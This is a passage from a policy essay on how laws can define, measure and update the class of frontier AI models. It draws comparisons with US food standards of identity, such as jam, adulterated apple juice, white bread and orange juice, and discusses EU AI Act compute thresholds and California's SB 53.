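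Evidence about the most capable models is more contested. Fudan University (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Even if one laboratory had collected all of these exchanges and each was a thousand tokens long, training the 70-billion-parameter model on them would take about 0.1 percent of the compute originally used to train it, so it would barely affect whether the model crossed a compute threshold.

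A White House memorandum in April asserted that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Other training may explain much of such a model's strength. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point and attributes the major gains to later reinforcement learning. A regulator would therefore struggle to show how much of a model's ability came from the model it was distilled from.

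### Counting, inheriting or testing

The law could instead test how the modified model behaves, regardless of how a firm made it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes that evaluators give the original and modified models a level in each of four broad cognitive domains. They would then add up the differences, counting gains and losses alike. If the levels went from 3, 3, 2 and 4 to 3, 4, 2 and 5, the total would be 2. The law would treat the modified model as new if the total exceeded a limit, which the study leaves to policymakers.

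Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question, with a correction for agreement by chance. This method detects narrower changes, but the result depends heavily on the questions. They prefer the broad profile because the EU defines general-purpose models by their breadth. However, a model fine-tuned to excel at one dangerous task could have almost the same profile as before. So could a model modified only to remove its refusals, because its capabilities would not have changed. They recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding tendencies to the profile in future work.

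Compute could stand in for these tests, but they argue that researchers would first have to measure how well it predicts changes in behaviour for each common method of modification. They also note that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects. The Commission bases its one-third figure on its expectation that modifications above that level will change a model significantly, and it cites no such measurements.

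A drafter therefore has three ways to classify a derived model, and they give different answers:

| Derived model | Count cumulative compute | Inherit the parent's status | Test the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model with light fine-tuning | In | In | In, if it still performs as well |
| Small student distilled from a frontier model | Out | In | In only if it performs well enough |
| Frontier model cut down until most of its ability is gone | In | In | Out |

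**Counting compute** is the easiest approach to apply, because nobody has to run a test or prove where a model came from. However, it misses distilled student models and keeps weakened copies in the class.

**Inheriting the parent's status** covers those students, but only if the regulator can find out which model was the parent. A developer that used fraudulent accounts will not volunteer this, although the teacher's developer has logs and a strong reason to share them. The law also has to specify how much of a teacher's output a model must be trained on to count as its student, since ordinary web text now includes a lot of AI writing. Inheritance also doesn't cover a powerful model whose parent was outside the class. California's SB 1047 had this gap. It covered copies of a covered model, including lightly fine-tuned ones, as "covered model derivatives", but Pistillo and Villalobos read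 it as ignoring fine-tuning if the starting model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however much compute the fine-tuning added.

**Testing the result** is the only one of the three that can exclude a model because it has become harmless. It has the drawbacks of any capability threshold, such as missing skills that nobody tests for.

An AI law could work like the reduced-fat rule, which lets a modified food keep the original's name under certain conditions and requires the company to disclose only what it changed. The law could presume that a modified copy of a covered model stays in the class, leave the main duties with the original developer, and require a downstream firm to report only changes that add a dangerous capability or remove a safeguard. For distilled models, it could require whoever trained the student model to test its capabilities if training cost more than a modest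 amount. New York's $5 million threshold might have been a reasonable starting point if the act had not exempted every developer that had spent less than $100 million.

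## Measuring and proving that a product is in the class

A class definition has no effect until someone can show that a particular product falls inside it. A food inspector can buy a product and have it tested in a laboratory, but an AI regulator cannot find out how much compute went into developing a model just by using it.

### What an inspector can do with a jar

The jam rule specifies the laboratory method for measuring soluble solids. When a food rule doesn't specify a method, the FDA's policy is to use the official methods of AOAC International, an association of analytical chemists, so a manufacturer can run the same test before the government does. Inspectors collect samples from warehouses and shops as well as factories. A manufacturer that doubts a result can ask for part of the government's sample and have its own chemist analyse it.

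Officials can also seize the goods, but how freely they can do so depends on the charge. A food that fails its standard of identity is misbranded. As the law stood in 1966, Forte explains, officials could generally make only one seizure of a misbranded food until they had won a judgment, unless they had reason to think it dangerous, fraudulently labelled or seriously misleading. Adulteration was a more serious charge, covering foods whose makers had left out a valuable ingredient, substituted something cheaper or hidden a defect. Officials could seize these foods in many places at once before any court had ruled. A company could usually recover misbranded goods by relabelling them. It could not recover watered tomatoes this way, because a court held in 1950 that an honest label did not make up for the added water.

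Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone meant to break the law. Under the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *United States v. Dotterweich*, a jury could convict a person who stood in a responsible relation to the offence but knew nothing about it. According to Forte, the maximum penalty for a first offence was a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, or three years and $10,000 if the offender intended to defraud.

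The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, once brought a case against a company for selling "preserves" with less than 45 percent fruit. Competitors can also sue. In 2014 the Supreme Court let POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company, sue Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that was 0.3 percent pomegranate and 0.2 percent blueberry. Shoppers cannot sue under the federal food act, but they do sue under state consumer-protection laws.

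### Apple juice without apples

In the late 1970s Beech-Nut, then the second-largest American baby food maker, began buying apple concentrate from a supplier that charged about a fifth less than the market price. Beech-Nut sold the product as 100 percent apple juice, but the concentrate was mostly sugar syrup, with malic acid (the main acid in apples), flavouring and caramel colour, and contained little or no apple.

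Ordinary checks compare a juice's sweetness, acidity and colour with the real thing, and a competent chemist can blend sugar and acid to match all of them. By about 1980 laboratories had a better test, which measured carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon. Corn and sugar cane take up more of it than apple trees do. On the scale that chemists use, apple sugar reads about −25 and corn syrup about −10, so for a mixture:

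reading ≈ (share of sugar from apples × −25) + (share from corn × −10)

A juice with 30 percent of its sugar from corn would read −20.5, and a laboratory would notice. But sugar beets take up carbon in the same way as apple trees and also read about −25. A drink made entirely from beet sugar could therefore pass, and beet sugar was among the ingredients of Beech-Nut's concentrate. (Chemists have since developed tests for beet sugar, and for a mirror-image form of malic acid that is common in the synthetic kind and almost absent from apples.)

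People did at least as much as chemistry to expose the fraud. Beech-Nut's head of research warned his superiors in 1981 that the concentrate was probably fake, but they wanted firmer proof and kept the supplier. In 1982 a private investigator working for an association of apple processors traced the concentrate to its source and told Beech-Nut. The company cancelled its contracts but kept selling the juice it had, and moved stock out of New York when officials took an interest.

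The company pleaded guilty to 215 felony counts in 1987 and paid a $2 million fine. Forte gives a maximum fine of $10,000 a count for offences with intent to defraud, which would have capped the total at $2.15 million. A jury convicted two executives in 1988. An appeals court overturned their food-law convictions because prosecutors had tried them in the wrong district, but it upheld one man's convictions for conspiracy and mail fraud.

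Nobody in the case disputed what apple juice was, but the definition failed for several years because the available tests could not tell a good fake from real juice. A definition can work only as well as its assay, the test that shows whether a product meets it. Forte suggests that reports of food fraud rose in the 1800s partly because analytical chemistry had made it possible to detect.

### Evidence that stays with the developer

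Training compute has no assay of this kind. Anyone can count a model's parameters if the developer publishes them, but the usual estimate of compute also requires the number of training tokens, which nobody can determine from the finished model.

The European Commission gives eight anonymous examples in an annex to its guidelines, and two of them show that a model's size can mislead an inspector about whether it exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so only the smaller model exceeds the threshold.

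A regulator therefore depends on the developer's own records, such as chip logs and token counts. Erben and colleagues point out that a company that rents out computing power could confirm how much a developer used without seeing any trade secrets. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no such provider to confirm its figures.

They also distinguish between checking a total that a developer has declared and making sure that no training run goes undeclared. A regulator can check a declared total by estimating it in two ways and comparing the results. To find an undeclared run, it would need whistleblowers or some way of monitoring large clusters of chips. Food inspectors similarly have to both test jars of jam and find unregistered factories, but an unregistered factory's jam eventually reaches shops, where inspectors can find it.

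### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's general rule for the systemic-risk threshold, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later training. For the lower threshold that marks a general-purpose model, the provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

Synthetic data can decide the result, because the count for private training data includes whatever the provider generates and then throws away. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections has it write 25 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and trains on those. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token trained on, the figures are:

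- original training: 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- generating 25 trillion tokens: 3.5 × 10^24
- training on 2.5 trillion tokens: 1.05 × 10^24

The total is about 1.09 × 10^25, and the Commission would presume that the model poses systemic risk. If the developer left out the compute used to generate the tokens it discarded, the total would be 7.7 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply. Only the developer knows how many tokens it discarded.

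When counting compute, a provider can leave out safety tests, failed experiments that only taught its staff something, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be unable to tell that data from other public text. These exclusions are sensible, but a provider can argue about what falls under each one.

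### Two estimates and a 30 percent margin

Providers may use any estimation method, and the Commission describes two. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

In one example, the Commission multiplies 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 by the chip's peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35 percent utilization, the result would be about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The architecture-based method calculates compute from the model's design, and for large dense language models it reduces to 6 × parameters × tokens.

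The methods draw on different records, so a regulator can check one against the other. Under the Commission's assumptions, training the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 3.5 million H100 hours. If the developer's bills showed 7 million hours, either its chips ran at about a quarter of their peak speed or it left some training out of the total.

The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent in the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could therefore belong to a model that is over the threshold. The same tolerance in the jam rule would let a jar with 31.5 parts of fruit pass as one with 45.

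That margin is generous, but the Commission has to accept estimates that providers make before training ends, and the uncertainty in the usual formula's multiplier alone would use it up. After training, the developer has logs of what the chips actually did, so a drafter could reasonably require a second figure with a smaller margin. California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the annex and prescribes no estimation method or margin.

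### When a developer must notify

A provider in the EU must estimate the model's total training compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the text of *Article 52* on the AI Act Service Desk requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total while it develops the model, and notify the Commission if the total exceeds the threshold or is going to.

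Erben and colleagues also favoured notification when a company commits resources to the run, but they wanted clearer guidance on how certain the company had to be. The Commission has answered that a provider must notify once it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. A developer with a history of overruns and a forecast of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, could dispute whether it meets that standard, though giving two weeks' notice would be little burden. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the provider.

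### Arguing a model out of the class

A provider can send arguments against the classification with its notice. The provider has to show that the model, despite its training compute, does not match the most advanced models. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools.

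The provider bears a heavy burden of proof. Its evidence must be substantial enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission decides, but before rejecting an argument it shows the provider a draft of the decision and gives it a chance to respond. The systemic-risk duties apply in the meantime, so a provider cannot delay them by filing a weak argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

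A provider cannot leave the class by pointing to safeguards, such as its model's refusal of dangerous requests, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk rather than as evidence that there is none. The filled-milk company lost on much the same point after it added the missing vitamins back to its product.

Developers may find it easier over time to argue that a model above the compute threshold is not capable enough to belong in the class. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and says it has no fixed capability level in mind. Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens and just passes 10^25 FLOP, while the leading models use ten times as much compute and score far higher. The developer would have a reasonable case, and the case for such a model would get stronger each year as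 the leading models improve. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, which would help this developer too.

No published Commission document appears to name a model that a provider has notified or contested, or that the Commission has designated. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models (reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 52 Procedure*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, 2026, with additional questions for those with systemic-risk models. The Office must therefore have some working list of these models. The commissioner responsible did not name the companies that received requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs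 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Checking the records

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, far more than the $1 million that New York and Illinois can charge for a first violation.

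The AI Office has also set up ways for other people to bring it evidence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. A separate complaint tool is open to anyone, but it covers AI systems rather than models. The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful of these for evidence about compute, because an engineer who worked on a training run knows roughly how large it was, much as Beech-Nut's head of research knew about the concentrate.

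Outsiders can check compliance with a duty to publish a document. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports an Irish research group's search for the training-data summaries that the Act requires. The group found 39 and thought that 20 more models should have had one. This is close to buying jars off the shelf to check a food, but outsiders cannot do the same for a compute total that only the Commission sees.

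Several civil-society groups argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

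### Why capability is harder to prove

A compute total at least has one correct value, but a capability score depends on the test and how evaluators run it, so two honest evaluators can score the same model differently.

The first step is to choose a benchmark. A model can match the leading models in mathematics but trail them badly in biology, and the term "high-impact capabilities" does not specify which subject matters. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission left the benchmarks to later legislation.

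The number of attempts can matter as much. If a model solves a hard task 20 percent of the time and the tester allows ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

Under a threshold of 50 percent, the model would be outside the class with one attempt and well inside it with ten. Both figures are correct, but the ten-attempt figure may be closer to what a determined user could achieve, provided the user can recognise a correct answer.

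Prompts and tools also change a model's scores. A model that fails a task when it has to answer directly may complete it when it can run code or search the web. The AI Act Service Desk says in its FAQ that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model. A regulator therefore has to test the model with tools, and the results may soon be out of date if someone releases a better tool.

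Chance also affects close cases. If a model scores 47 percent on a test of 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, so a regulator could not tell from the result whether the model's true ability is above or below 50 percent. A developer with a reason to stay out of the class could make results understate what its model can do, so a regulator should be able to run the tests itself.

Outsiders cannot see many of these decisions. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Hers is an opinion piece, but the point applies to any threshold based on test scores. The European Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first. In its *Call for participants*, it has asked experts for advice on embedded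 evaluations, and Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

A drafter can borrow part of the approach used in food standards by writing the test conditions into the rule, including the tools, the number of attempts and the number of questions. The rest does not transfer, because the questions in a capability test have to stay secret. A jam maker can run the official test itself without changing the jam, but a developer can never be quite sure of its model's result in advance.

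### Verification under SB 53

California relies even more on developers' own accounts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the approach behind SB 53. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

The study supports this bargain but treats the verification half as unfinished. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California faces at the start of implementation. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives incident reports.

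The study emphasizes risks and safeguards, which is reasonable for large, well-known developers. Verifying that a model belongs to the class is a separate task and matters most when the developer has filed nothing. If a company says its model took 9 × 10^25 operations, California has no report to check and no published accounting rules for checking the figure. A drafter could fix much of this cheaply by requiring any developer above a lower line, such as the 3 × 10^25 operations suggested earlier for a confidential notice, to keep its chip logs, token counts and a copy of the finished model for several years. The regulator would rarely need to examine this material, but could use it to measure the operations again, much as a food inspector retests a retained sample.

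## Keeping the definition current and open to challenge

The product usually changes faster than its legal definition. The FDA took eleven years to set its standard for white bread, and in that time the industry invented ingredients that were unknown when the hearings began. How well a definition keeps up depends partly on who can propose a change and what they have to prove.

### Eleven years of bread

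The hearings opened in 1941, according to *Bread and Butter Policy*, Gordon Bettencourt's (2022) history of the food standards. They stopped for the war, resumed in 1943, stopped again, and reopened in 1948 to consider "new optional ingredients". They closed in September 1949 after producing about 7,000 pages of testimony, and the FDA issued the standard in May 1952.

The first round of hearings had dealt with most of the disputes. The FDA accepted most of the newer fats and emulsifiers (which help fat and water mix) and rejected some dough conditioners, but the war put the results on hold. By the time the hearings reopened, manufacturers had a new family of softeners, the polyoxyethylene monostearates, which the FDA also had to decide on. The Atlas Powder Company, an explosives firm that had moved into food chemicals, was one maker. A newspaper columnist wrote that a pound of "this gook"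 and five pounds of water could replace six pounds of fat.

The manufacturer asked the FDA to admit all 27 of its emulsifiers, though some had undergone much less testing than others. According to the FDA's history, observers thought a request for just a few might have succeeded. The shortening makers, who stood to lose sales, opposed all of them.

FDA officials doubted that the bread softeners were safe, but safety was not part of the legal test for a food standard, so they argued that soft bread deceived shoppers. Days of the hearings dealt with what people concluded when they squeezed a loaf.

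The final standard excluded the new softeners, which the shortening makers had opposed. It allowed lecithin and two older emulsifiers, monoglycerides and diglycerides, because they came from natural fats, but only alongside shortening and in limited amounts. The FDA allowed monoglycerides and diglycerides although the General Federation of Women's Clubs, which petitioned Congress in 1949 to ban non-nutritive ingredients, had named both as unsuitable for bread. The shortening makers didn't necessarily decide the result, because the FDA had its own doubts about the new softeners.

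Emulsifiers in processed cheese met much less opposition. In 1950 the FDA issued standards that let them make up as much as 3 percent of the product, and Gordon Bettencourt found no sign of a protest. She suggests that few people noticed because the FDA was setting dozens of cheese standards at once, and that shoppers who disliked the additives could still buy ordinary cheese. When an agency receives no objections, the reason may be that nobody outside the industry commented.

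In 1958, Congress required manufacturers to show that a new additive was safe before using it. This gave food safety its own procedure, so the FDA no longer had to present safety concerns as concerns about deception.

The EU's AI Act has a milder version of the problem the FDA faced with bread. Under Article 51(3), as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, the Commission amends the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". If models trained with 10^24 FLOP turned out to be dangerous while the leading models remained far ahead of them, the Commission would have trouble arguing that a lower threshold reflected the state of the art, though it could still try to designate the models individually. If a definition exists because of danger, a statute that lets an agency change the definition should list danger as a reason for doing so.

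### Who may start a change

Under the original 1938 act, the FDA could begin work on a standard on its own initiative or at the request of an industry or a substantial part of one. It had to hold a hearing even if nobody objected. In 1954, Congress allowed any interested person to start the process and allowed the FDA to skip the hearing if there were no objections.

According to the FDA's history, the amendment made hearings unwieldy and opened them to trade wars. Its main example is bread, but the bread standard was final two years before the amendment, so rivals evidently had plenty of room to fight under the old rules. The later peanut butter hearings are a better example of delay, though they also gave a consumer group a chance to argue for more peanuts.

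The trial-like hearings caused more of the trouble than the number of people who could ask for a change. In 1990 Congress dropped these hearings for most food standards, keeping them mainly for changes to the dairy and maple syrup standards. For other foods, the FDA now publishes a proposal, takes written comments and issues a final rule.

AI laws give outsiders less opportunity to challenge a definition. Under the EU AI Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for that model to be reassessed after six months if it has new reasons, but the Act creates no equivalent right to challenge the 10^25 threshold itself. A legislature could let anyone submit evidence that a threshold is wrong and require a written answer within, say, 180 days. This would keep the useful part of the 1954 amendment without the hearings.

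### Obsolete standards, weak oranges and salt

In July 2025, the FDA announced action on 52 obsolete standards, but according to the agency it only proposed revoking 41 of them, 18 for dairy products and 23 for other foods such as macaroni and fish. The other 11 revocations were in a direct final rule, which an agency uses when it expects no opposition.

Those 11 standards covered foods such as canned field corn and canned peaches sweetened with saccharin. The FDA's *Revocation of Food Standards for 11 Products Not Currently Sold* (2025) explains that staff searched supermarket scanner data, commercial databases and the internet and found no sales. The agency estimated that the rule would have zero costs and zero benefits. The rule was due to take effect that September unless someone filed a significant adverse comment within 30 days. The announcement could therefore remove at most 11 standards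 by itself. To revoke the other 41, the FDA would have to consider comments and issue final rules.

An outdated standard does little harm if nobody sells the food, but the outdated standard for orange juice was costly. It set a minimum of 10.5 degrees Brix, a measure of dissolved sugar and other solids, and by the 2020s juice from many healthy Florida oranges fell below it. Citrus greening, a bacterial disease, had weakened the trees, and hurricanes and freezes had damaged them further. A processor whose juice measured 10.2 had to blend in sweeter juice, some of it imported.

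Florida's growers and processors petitioned for a lower figure in 2022. The FDA proposed one in August 2025, and in July 2026 it announced a final rule that cut the minimum, which was more than 60 years old, to 10. *Florida citrus leaders praise FDA's change in sugar standards for OJ* (Turner, 2026) reported that the change would take effect on a Monday that month. *Cammack, Lee, Franklin commend new FDA rule updating orange juice standard* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the FDA expects manufacturers to save more than $50 million a year.

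The new minimum is about 5 percent lower than the old one, so shoppers may get slightly weaker juice under the same name. The FDA had refused a similar concession on peanut butter, where manufacturers could meet the higher figure but preferred not to pay for the peanuts. In the juice case, Florida's oranges had changed. An agency asked to relax a numerical requirement needs to know whether the ingredients have changed or firms want to spend less on them, and it should not rely only on those firms to find out.

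The FDA's salt rule shows how an agency can update many definitions at once. Most of the affected standards required or allowed salt but not salt substitutes, so a company that wanted to reduce sodium in sour cream or canned tuna could not simply replace the salt with a substitute. The October 2026 rule amended 80 standards, and another 59 changed automatically because they refer to those 80 (Crawford, 2026, *FDA allows salt substitutes in 139 standardized foods*).

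The state AI laws lack this advantage. New York and Illinois copied California's 10^26 figure into their own statutes, so their figures won't change if California's does. They could have referred to California's definition instead, but courts in some states object when a legislature adopts another government's future changes in advance. The FDA's method is easy to use within a single statute. The EU's systemic-risk duties all depend on the classification in Article 51, so the Commission would need to change the threshold only once.

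### Testing a change before adopting it

Under 21 CFR 130.17, the FDA can give a food company a temporary permit to test-market a product that doesn't meet its standard, so that the company can collect evidence for a petition to amend the standard. The application must explain how the product differs and where the company will sell it. The label must make the difference clear to shoppers, and the FDA publishes a notice of the permit. The test normally lasts up to 15 months, but the FDA can extend it if the company has petitioned for a permanent change.

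White chocolate got its legal name after a period of temporary permits. It contains cocoa butter but none of the brown cocoa solids that the old chocolate standards required. Hershey and other companies sold it under the permits in the 1990s, and the FDA gave it its own standard in 2002.

A temporary exemption would be riskier for a frontier model, because the exempt model might be the one the regulator most needs to see. The regulator could test the proposed definition instead. Suppose it is considering replacing the 10^26-operation threshold with a capability threshold. For 15 months, it could ask developers of models above 3 × 10^25 operations to run the proposed test and report the results confidentially, while their legal duties stayed the same. It would then know which models the new definition would add or remove. It might also learn that developers could not agree on how to run the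 test, a problem that would be much easier to fix before the definition took effect.

### Changing the compute figures

The difficulty of changing a figure depends on where a legislature or agency has put it.

| Figure | Location | Who can change it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models | Commission guidelines | Commission | Revise the guidelines |
| EU: 10^25 FLOP for the presumption of systemic risk | AI Act | Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
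| California: 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | State statute | Legislature | New statute, after the state technology department's advice |
| US food standards | Federal regulations | FDA | Proposal, public comments and final rule |

The EU's 10^23 figure is the easiest of these to change, and Orrick expects the guidelines to keep evolving with the technology.

To change the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a measure that amends limited parts of a law without a full vote. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission says in its questions and answers that it could adjust the threshold or add others.

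The European Commission has discussed updating the AI Act's compute threshold since at least the summer of 2025, when it planned to brief member states that September (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note from February 2026 that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update.

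No change appears to have followed. Uuk's summary of the November 2026 meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, includes a review of recent technology but no decision on the threshold. Meanwhile, the EU's legislators amended the AI Act itself, postponing several deadlines, partly because technical standards were late. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives its adoption date as May 29, 2026. This supposedly slower procedure took about six months, so the delay over the threshold probably has more to do with disagreement than with procedure.

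There is a real disagreement to resolve. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that a higher threshold would fit the EU's effort to reduce regulatory burdens, while a lower one would recognise that DeepSeek and others can build capable models with less compute. Suppose that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year and that efficiency improves threefold. Three years after the EU settled on 10^25 FLOP, the two approaches would give:

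- a threshold that keeps its position relative to the largest models: 10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP
- a threshold that covers any model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP at the start: 10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The first is more than 1,700 times the second, and better data on training runs would not show which is right. The Act's wording supports the first, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A legislature that wants the second should say so in the statute, or its agency may spend years arguing over which direction to go.

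California has set a firmer schedule than the EU but given its agency less power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell early that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Only the legislature can act on its recommendations. The schedule at least ensures a yearly review of the figures, which the EU's phrase "when necessary" does not.

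### The supercomputer limits

In the 1990s, US export rules defined a supercomputer by a minimum speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that ordinary commercial machines soon passed that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers.

For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia, the limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. That is a 27-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every 15 months. In 1997, Congress made the limit harder to keep current by requiring the president to report some increases 180 days before they took effect. With performance doubling every 15 months, a limit that was right when reported would be about a quarter too low when it took effect. Congress later cut the notice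 period to 60 days.

Eventually the unit itself stopped being useful, because it measured the theoretical speed of one machine and buyers could get more computing power by linking many ordinary computers together. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

An agency that could only raise or lower the MTOPS threshold could not have fixed this. California's vetoed SB 1047 would similarly have let an agency change the compute thresholds but not replace compute with another measure. Training compute could fail in much the same way if developers get more of a model's ability from computing done while it answers. The European Commission has somewhat broader power, because it can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to classify models.

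### What Loper Bright changed

A US agency that updates a definition normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them and wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This can take from a few months to several years, and White House review of important rules often adds several months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on AI chip exports. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline for the final rule.

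The agency then has to defend its definition in court. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means and follow the agency only if its reasoning persuades them.

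*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains the difference with a case about electric motors. A federal statute was meant to make "small electric motors" more efficient, and in 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted the term to mean motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court upheld the department's reading because the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. Today a court would probably choose the better of the two readings itself, unless it found that Congress had left the choice to the department.

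Suppose Congress placed duties on developers of "frontier models" without setting a numerical threshold or telling an agency to set one. If the agency picked 10^25 operations and a developer argued for 10^26, a judge would have to decide which reading fit the statute better, and the ordinary meaning of "frontier" would not help much.

Congress can avoid most of this trouble by expressly telling an agency to define the term. Section 401 of the food act directs the secretary to set a "reasonable definition and standard of identity", so an FDA decision that jam needs 45 parts of fruit is legally secure. The FDA's 1973 definition of "imitation", which the D.C. Circuit upheld mainly because it was reasonable, would be less secure if a court considered it for the first time today.

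Express authority has limits too. If a statute lets an agency set a compute figure, a court might not let it switch to a capability test. If the authority is very broad, a developer could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. A sensible drafter would let the agency change both the number and the property it measures, and would list the permitted reasons for doing so. These doctrines concern federal agencies, so they would not directly affect a California agency acting under state law.

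### Producers who write the rules

Gordon Bettencourt argues that food standards have represented government and industry better than consumers, because companies had better access to the process of proposing and amending them. She describes producers who invoked the standards against newer competitors. Dairy groups have argued that plant-based products break the standards even when the name includes a qualifier, as in "almond milk".

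Her evidence shows that producers had more influence, but it doesn't show that shoppers gained nothing. The jam standard stopped producers from selling spreads with too little fruit as jam, and the large peanut butter companies lost their fight for a lower minimum peanut content.

An AI company could support duties that take a larger share of a rival's revenue than of its own, although it can't use a frontier-model definition to keep a valuable name from that rival. If compliance costs $5 million a year whatever the company's size, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might accept the cost if it slowed down the smaller one.

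David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, raised a version of this objection in October 2026, in a post about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

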